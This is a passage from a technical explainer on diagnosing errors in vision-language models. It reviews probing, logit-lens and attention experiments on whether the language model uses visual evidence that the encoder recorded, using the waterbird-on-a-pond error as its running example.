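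Removing heads seems much simpler in CLIP than in a language model. Removing just one head from ViT-L/14 raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by seven points. But that edit acts on the final vector, so no other head can respond to it, whereas experiments on language models change the running network, where later heads can compensate. Some of the difference therefore comes from the type of intervention. To stop a language model from using the pond, one would probably have to switch off a group of heads and check that others don't take over.

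### Reading visual tokens with a language model's sparse autoencoder

The logit lens is limited to single vocabulary entries, many of which are fragments of words. Researchers have already trained sparse autoencoders for several language models and given hundreds of thousands of their features labels such as "terms and concepts related to birds". *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses these labels to describe visual tokens. Its method, VISTA, doesn't need a new autoencoder for images or new labels.

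The difficulty is that these autoencoders have learned only from text. In Google's Gemma-2 models, they reconstructed ordinary visual tokens poorly until the last layers. In Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B, the match stayed poor throughout. VISTA therefore trains the projector with an additional loss,

total loss = next-word loss + average of ‖SAE(e) − e‖²,

where e is a visual token in one of the first five layers and SAE(e) is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The encoder and the language model stay frozen, so only the projector learns to produce tokens that the text autoencoder can describe.

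To check the labels, Kravets and colleagues took the three most active features in each layer and had another model judge whether at least one described something visible in the image. For DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, the match rate was about three times as high with the added loss as without it.

They also tested whether a feature is active in the right place. For features whose labels name an object in the picture, they checked whether the token with the highest activation lay inside the object's bounding box. The table gives the proportion of these features for which it did, across three encoders and three language models. I-JEPA is an encoder trained without text to predict the content of hidden parts of an image.

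| Encoder | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.913 |
| I-JEPA | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.770 |
| CLIP | 0.201 | 0.642 | 0.261 |

DINOv2 does best with every language model. Kravets and colleagues attribute CLIP's low scores to its training, which compares whole images with whole captions and does little to make it keep local details in place. However, the score measures the encoder, projector, language model and autoencoder together, and CLIP's score triples when Gemma-2-9B replaces Gemma-2-2B, although the encoder is the same. CLIP's patch tokens must therefore contain more information about location than the score of 0.201 suggests. The token-replacement experiments support this, since LLaVA-1.5 also uses CLIP and usually fails to identify an object after losing the tokens on and around it.

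To test cause and effect, Kravets and colleagues edited the tokens on an object by subtracting the direction of one feature or adding another. With DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, subtracting the object's feature removed the object from the description in 96 of 100 images, but in 49 of these the new description included details that weren't in the picture. In one case, subtracting "cat" from an image of a cat on a couch produced a description of a person on the couch. Without the added training loss, the same edit failed in 88 images. With CLIP, it failed in 78 even with that loss, so VISTA's advantage over earlier methods, which edit CLIP's own features, depends on using DINOv2.

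To test for a misleading background, one could subtract a "lake" feature from the pond's tokens and see whether the answer changes from "waterbird" to "landbird". The cat example shows a risk, because the language model may replace the lake with something else that also suggests a waterbird. As with TextSpan's pool of texts, the available labels are limited, so a visual cue with no matching feature in the text autoencoder gets a broader label or none. Like the Logit Lens Loss, VISTA changes the model to make it readable, so its labels describe the retrained model and may not apply to the one that gave the wrong answer.

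## Testing whether the language model uses what the encoder recorded

When LLaVA mistakes a landbird on a pond for a waterbird, the remedy depends on what its visual tokens contain. If they contain no information about the type of bird, the encoder needs work. If they do contain it, the language model had the information and still gave the wrong answer. To tell the two cases apart, researchers look for the fact inside the model:

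1. Train a probe to read the fact from the encoder's output.
2. Train another to read it from the language model's layers.
3. Compare both with the answer.

| Encoder probe | Language model probe | Likely reason for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | The encoder didn't record the fact |
| Succeeds | Fails | The projector or the language model lost it |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The language model had the fact but didn't use it |
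| Fails | Succeeds | The language model worked it out from other information, then didn't use it |

Most recent studies that use such tests attribute many errors to the language model or its connection to the encoder. The number depends heavily on the probe and the task.

### How probes mislead

Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, point out that even a successful probe may rely on features that the model doesn't use or uses for something else. A probe may also detect something other than what it was meant to, such as the background instead of the bird.

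A failed linear probe doesn't prove that information is missing, because the model may store it in a non-linear form. Suppose two numbers in a vector are each 1 or −1, and the bird is a waterbird whenever they are equal. The waterbirds are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the landbirds are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear probe applies a threshold to a weighted sum, so it can get at most three of these four cases right, but a small network can learn the rule. A probe that reads one token can also miss information that the model has spread over many.

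A probe may succeed partly because of its own training. To check this, Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, retrained their probes on a language model with random weights. The probes did much better on the trained models, so their scores reflected something those models had learned.

### Reading positions from scatter plots

Tartaglini and colleagues applied the full comparison to simple charts. They drew 768 scatter plots with 1 to 16 points, each with a unique combination of shape and colour, and asked three models 3,968 questions about counts, positions, distances, extremes and averages. LLaMA-3.2 (11B) answered 55.0% correctly, LLaVA-OneVision (7B) 55.7% and InternVL3 (14B) 69.3%. All three always counted correctly when a plot had one point and never did when it had 16.

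For each of the 16 kinds of point, they trained a linear probe at every layer to predict its coordinates. They used 1,200 images for training and 400 for testing, and the test images had the points at positions that didn't occur in training. In all three encoders, the probes reached 100% accuracy. In the language models, their accuracy was lower:

- In LLaVA-OneVision, it dropped sharply and didn't recover.
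- In LLaMA-3.2, it rose gradually but never reached the encoder's level.
- In InternVL3, it stayed relatively high.

The models' own answers followed a similar pattern. When asked to list the coordinates of every point, InternVL3 was nearly perfect even on crowded plots, where the accuracy of the other two models fell to about 20%.

Lower probe accuracy in the language model could mean that the information is stored non-linearly rather than lost. Probe results for LLaMA-3.2 are also harder to interpret because its input sequence has no visual tokens. Its language layers receive information from the encoder through separate attention layers, so a probe on the language layers can detect only what they have already received.

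In a second experiment, Tartaglini and colleagues wrote the correct coordinates into each model's reasoning before it answered. This experiment provides stronger evidence because it changed the models' answers. LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision improved substantially, so many of their errors came from failing to get the correct coordinates rather than from the arithmetic that followed. InternVL3, which already listed coordinates well, changed little.

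However, giving the models the correct coordinates made their answers worse on questions about larger patterns, where they had to judge correlations, clusters, curve types and outliers in plots of 16 to 128 points. Training on 100,000 examples of both kinds of question helped more, but the best model reached only 85.9%.

### How many errors come from unused evidence

*Encoded but Unused*, published in October 2026, estimates the share of a model's errors that occur even though its visual tokens contain the evidence for the right answer. The researchers tested LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions such as "What is the color of the traffic light?", each with a fixed list of possible answers. They used 6,074 photographs averaging more than 17 objects each, and asked only about colour, material and shape, which one can judge from the object alone.

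Their probe, VELens, reads the visual tokens inside a hand-drawn box around the object. At every layer, it ranks the language model's vocabulary as the logit lens does and counts how many wrong colours rank below the right one. A simple classifier combines the scores from all layers. A second probe checks whether the model represents the object itself in that region, and evidence counts as present only if both probes find it.

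For colour in LLaVA, the rank-based probe distinguished correct from incorrect colours with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe based on the highest probability of the colour word scored 0.79 on the same tokens, so a researcher using only that probe would have concluded far more often that the evidence was missing.

VELens found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because the probe can be wrong, the researchers also calculated lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%.

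Let μ be the true share of errors in which the evidence is present, n the share in which the probe finds none, and s the probability that the probe finds none when the evidence really is missing. Cases of missing evidence that the probe correctly identifies make up s(1 − μ) of all errors. They can't outnumber all the cases in which the probe finds nothing, so

n ≥ s(1 − μ), and therefore μ ≥ 1 − n/s.

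For LLaVA, n is 15.6%. If the probe never reported evidence that wasn't there, s would be 1 and the lower bound would be 84.4%. Nobody can measure s directly, because nobody knows which errors lack the evidence. The researchers therefore estimated s by adding moderate noise to the object in every photograph the model got wrong and measuring how often the probe then found nothing. They assume that the real s is at least this high.

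The published bounds imply an s of about 69% for LLaVA and 77% for Qwen. They therefore rest on the assumption that, when evidence is missing, the probe falsely reports it in at most 31% of cases for LLaVA and 23% for Qwen. If the actual rate for LLaVA were 50%, its lower bound would fall to 69%, and at 75% it would fall to 38%.

The assumption seems reasonable for LLaVA. When the researchers replaced almost all of the object with noise, the probe found evidence in only 10.4% of the errors, so the surroundings alone rarely trigger it. But the noise hides what the object is as well as its colour, so this test can't show whether the probe sometimes predicts "yellow" because the object is recognisable as a banana.

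The upper bound on μ is the share of errors with detected evidence divided by t, the probability that the probe finds evidence that is present. To estimate t, the researchers blurred everything except the object, which should make the evidence easier to find. For LLaVA, detection rose only from 86.5% to 88.8%. This gives an upper bound of about 97%, which rules out very little.

Even if the bounds hold, "unused" covers several kinds of failure. The probe gets the object's location from the box, while the model has to find the object among many others. If the model reports the colour of a nearby car instead of the traffic light's, the error counts as unused evidence, even though the model did use visual evidence from the wrong place.

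To test whether better use of the evidence would correct errors, the researchers increased attention from the question to the object's tokens by a factor of about seven before renormalising. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which VELens had found evidence and 12% of those in which it hadn't. The difference supports the diagnosis of unused evidence. However, about three-quarters of the errors with supposedly unused evidence remained, and some of the 12% probably had evidence that the probe missed. The change also made 4.74% of the previously correct answers wrong, and it requires knowing where the object is.

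The method suits questions that a model can answer from one object. For counting and spatial relations, it would have to combine evidence from several regions. Classifying a bird as a waterbird takes knowledge as well as visual evidence, so a model could recognise a puffin and still not know that puffins count as waterbirds. The error would then come from missing knowledge rather than from a failure to recognise the bird or to use visual evidence.

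### Blurring the object the question is about

Another way to test use is to change the image and see whether the answer changes. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the region most relevant to each question and measured how far the model's probabilities for the next word moved:

sensitivity = KL(probabilities with the original image ‖ probabilities with the blurred image).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Across six models and three sets of questions, between 40% and 97% of the examples had a KL divergence below 0.05.

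Zhang then took 83 examples on which Qwen3-VL-8B scored below 0.05 and trained a linear probe on each model's encoder to distinguish blurred from original images. The table shows the probe's accuracy (chance is 50%) and the percentage of examples in which the model's most likely next word changed.

| Model | Probe accuracy, insensitive examples | Most likely word changed | Probe accuracy, sensitive examples |
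|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.4 | 2.4 | 89.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.4 | 6.0 | 88.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 74.1 | 8.4 | 88.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72.2 | 6.0 | 85.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 78.9 | 10.8 | 90.6 |
| Idefics3-8B | 75.3 | 8.4 | 87.6 |

The encoders registered many of the blurs, yet the most likely word changed in only two to nine of the 83 examples. Zhang concludes that the information reaches the encoder's output but not the answer.

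The comparison exaggerates the problem in two ways. First, Zhang selected the examples because Qwen3-VL's output barely changed on them, so its low rate of changed words follows from the selection. Other models' outputs also tend to change little on these examples, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between models. Second, Zhang subtracts the percentage of changed words from the probe's accuracy and reports a gap of 66 to 71 points. Even a probe that guessed at random would produce a gap of about 40 to 48 points.

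More importantly, an answer that doesn't change may be correct. "Spoon" is still the right answer for a picture of a spoon after it is blurred, and "no" is still the right answer about an object that isn't in the picture. On POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether objects are present, Qwen3-VL got 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of the examples wrong and none of the most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, the benchmark of image pairs that CLIP confuses, it made more errors on the most sensitive examples (25.0%) than on the least sensitive (15.0%).

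A probe for blur also doesn't test whether the encoder recorded the fact the question asks about. A more informative test would edit the image so that the right answer changes, for example by replacing a red traffic light with a green one, and then probe for the colour. If the probe's reading changed but the model's answer didn't, the model would clearly have failed to use what the encoder recorded.

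### Comparing answers with what attention can copy

In a language model's attention heads, each visual token has a key, which determines how strongly later tokens attend to it, and a value, which is the information they copy. Benlin Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, tested the values directly on tasks such as outlining objects and matching points between images. They compared three stages of LLaVA-OneVision 7B: the output of its projector, the best-scoring set of values in its language model, and the SigLIP encoder it was built from, before any further training. Higher scores are better.

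| Task | After the projector | Best values in the language model | Original SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the foreground | 24.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| Outlining the object that several images share | 58.4 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
| Outlining an object from its class name | 51.1 | 54.6 | 59.1 |
| Outlining an object from a description | 59.6 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Matching points between images | 36.9 | 46.1 | 41.6 |
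| Following an object through a video | 57.4 | 65.8 | 59.8 |

The projected features scored 2 to 8 points below the original SigLIP on every task, so joint training or the projector removed some usable information. The language model's best values beat the projected features on every task and the original encoder on three. Part of that improvement may come from selection, because the researchers took the best result over all heads and layers but had only one set of projected features.

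Benlin Liu and colleagues then gave the model multiple-choice questions and checked whether the values alone were enough to answer them correctly. For questions about art style, for example, they averaged each image's values and picked the image whose average was most similar to that of the image in the question. The table gives percentages of all questions.

| Task | Model right | Values right, model wrong | Values wrong, model right |
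|---|---|---|---|
| Art style | 53.8 | 33.3 | 6.0 |
| Visual similarity | 79.3 | 18.5 | 6.7 |
| Matching points | 36.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

When the model answered incorrectly, the values still indicated the right answer in 72% of cases on art style and 89% on visual similarity, but in only 12% on point matching. Unused information is therefore not the main cause of the model's errors on point matching.

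Guessing inflates the figures for art style and visual similarity, because those questions have only two options. If the answers read from the values are random whenever the values lack the information, half of those answers will still be right. Correcting for this reduces the art-style figure from 33.3% of questions to about 20%, or 44% of the model's errors. For visual similarity, the corrected share of errors is still about 79%.

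The language model also seems to copy information that doesn't help. Some visual tokens have keys that hardly vary between images, and Benlin Liu and colleagues suspect that these tokens carry artefacts in the later layers. When they stopped the text from attending to these tokens in the last ten layers, LLaVA-OneVision's score on POPE rose from 78.1 to 81.2. The same change in early layers made the model much worse. Unlike removing location heads from CLIP, this edit needs no label for a misleading cue and doesn't target any particular kind of error.

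The paper cites *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) as independent support. Fu and colleagues also found that vision-language models can do worse than their own encoders and underuse the visual information they have.

### Language models that repair weak visual features

A language model can sometimes make up for incomplete features from the encoder. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) studied this with parts of objects, such as a cat's ear or a horse's tail. A patch of brown fur is hard to name on its own, so a model needs information from the rest of the animal.

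They used 567 photographs with 2,840 labelled parts and applied the logit lens to the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5, BakLLaVA and TinyLLaVA, all built on CLIP's ViT-L/14. If the right word has rank r in a vocabulary of V entries, its score is

1 − log r / log V.

With 32,000 entries, rank 1 scores 1, rank 10 scores 0.78 and rank 100 scores 0.56. Each part's score is the best among the patches that cover it. The intact 7B and 13B models averaged about 0.8 or higher.

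The researchers then blocked attention between the part's patches and the rest of the image, in the encoder, in the language model, or in both:

- Blocking it only in the language model lowered the scores slightly, so the encoder had already supplied most of the necessary context.
- Blocking it in both made the scores collapse.
- Blocking it only in the encoder left the scores much closer to those of the intact model, because the language model supplied much of the missing context itself.

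LLaVA-1.5 13B compensated better than the smaller models. When its encoder lost this attention in the last six of its 24 layers, the model scored almost the same as when it was intact. But even the 13B model couldn't fully replace what the earlier encoder layers contribute. The right word also emerged later in the language model as the researchers blocked this attention in more encoder layers.

This doesn't conflict with the evidence that language models leave visual information unused, because Takishita and colleagues measured how well one can read the visual tokens, not whether the model answers questions correctly.

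The experiment cut a part off from its surroundings in the encoder, but the surrounding patches kept their own information, so the language model could combine the pieces later. The language model could not have recovered information that the encoder had removed from every patch. All the animals were also large, filling at least a fifth of the picture.

The same ability could undo an edit meant to remove a misleading cue. If someone switches off an encoder head that copies "water" from the pond's patches to the bird's, the pond's own tokens still represent water, and the language model can copy that information to the bird's tokens or use it directly in the answer. To test for this, one would have to probe for the background before and after the language model's layers and compare the answers with and without the edit. Even if the edit had little effect on the answers, the encoder head might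 still have been the right one to switch off.

### Cues in the image and expectations from text

A vision-language model can learn a misleading association, such as one between water and waterbirds, in at least three places. The encoder may learn it from captioned images and mix information about the water into its representation of the bird. The projector and language model may learn it when developers train them together on images. Or the language model may have learned from text alone that birds on lakes are usually waterbirds. In the last case, the encoder can represent a landbird and a lake correctly, but the language model makes an error by giving the lake too much weight.

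None of the experiments above tests a background that is linked to a class, but two of them offer indirect evidence. On 200 examples, Zhang compared blurring the relevant region with blurring the whole image in Qwen3-VL. Blurring the region left the output nearly unchanged in 41.5% of the examples, compared with 6.0% for blurring the whole image. In roughly a third of the examples, then, the output depended on the image but hardly on the object. The model may have used the surroundings in these cases, but it is also possible that the software that located the object chose the wrong region, and a completely blurred photograph is unusual enough to change the output by itself.

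*Encoded but Unused* instead blurred the surroundings and left the object sharp. LLaVA's error rate fell from 39.2% to 36.6%, so details of the surroundings probably caused few of its errors. But the questions were about properties for which the surroundings matter little, and the blur kept large areas of colour, so a pond, for example, would still have been recognisable.

One could separate the possible sources by combining a change of background with a probe and a sentence about the scene. The table gives invented results for two models that make the same number of errors.

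| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "waterbird" for a landbird in a forest | 5% | 5% |
| Answers "waterbird" for a landbird on a pond | 40% | 40% |
| Probe identifies the landbird on the pond from the visual tokens | 62% | 96% |
| Answers "waterbird" for the forest photo when the question adds "The photo was taken at a lake" | 7% | 33% |

In Model A, the pond makes the bird harder to read from the tokens before the language model processes them, and mentioning a lake has little effect, so the encoder or the projector is the likely source of the problem. In Model B, the information about the bird is intact, but the word "lake" misleads the model almost as much as a pond in the image does. The main problem is that the language model associates lakes with waterbirds, and removing heads from the encoder would help only by hiding the water. A real model probably has both problems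 to some degree.

The sentence has to come after the image, because visual tokens can copy information from text that precedes them. Benlin Liu and colleagues found that putting a correct description before a night-time photograph of a motorway raised the score for outlining objects from 63.4 to 68.2, while a wrong description lowered it to 62.1. If a sentence about a lake came before the image, it could change the visual tokens, and the test would no longer separate the effect of the image from that of the text.

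Leaving out the image tests for simpler expectations. Zhang cites 2018 research by Agrawal and colleagues showing that models can answer questions about images without using them. A model that always answers "yellow" when asked about the colour of a banana will do so with a blank image or none at all, and changing the background won't affect its answer. The waterbird error is different because the association can mislead the model only if it detects the pond.

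One could find out when Model B learned its association by asking the same question, in text alone, of the language model it was built from. Singh and colleagues made this kind of comparison between Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, and between Mistral Nemo and Pixtral. They gave the models code that draws rectangles and trapeziums and asked how many of each the picture would contain. The models trained on images did about as well as their text-only counterparts, and both did far worse than the image-trained models did when given the picture. Probes recovered no more information about the shapes from the image-trained models' representations of the code than from the text-only models'. Another test with ordinary photographs and captions gave similar results.

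Training on images seems to leave a language model's representations of text largely unchanged, at least for these tasks. If the original language model already associates lakes with waterbirds, the association probably comes from text. If the association appears only after training on images, the developers should look for it in the captions and conversations they used. Takishita and colleagues counted how often animals and their parts appeared together in the text of LLaVA's image training, and found no clear relationship between these counts and how well they could read those parts from the visual tokens. They didn't count CLIP's captions or the much larger body of text from which the language model first learned.
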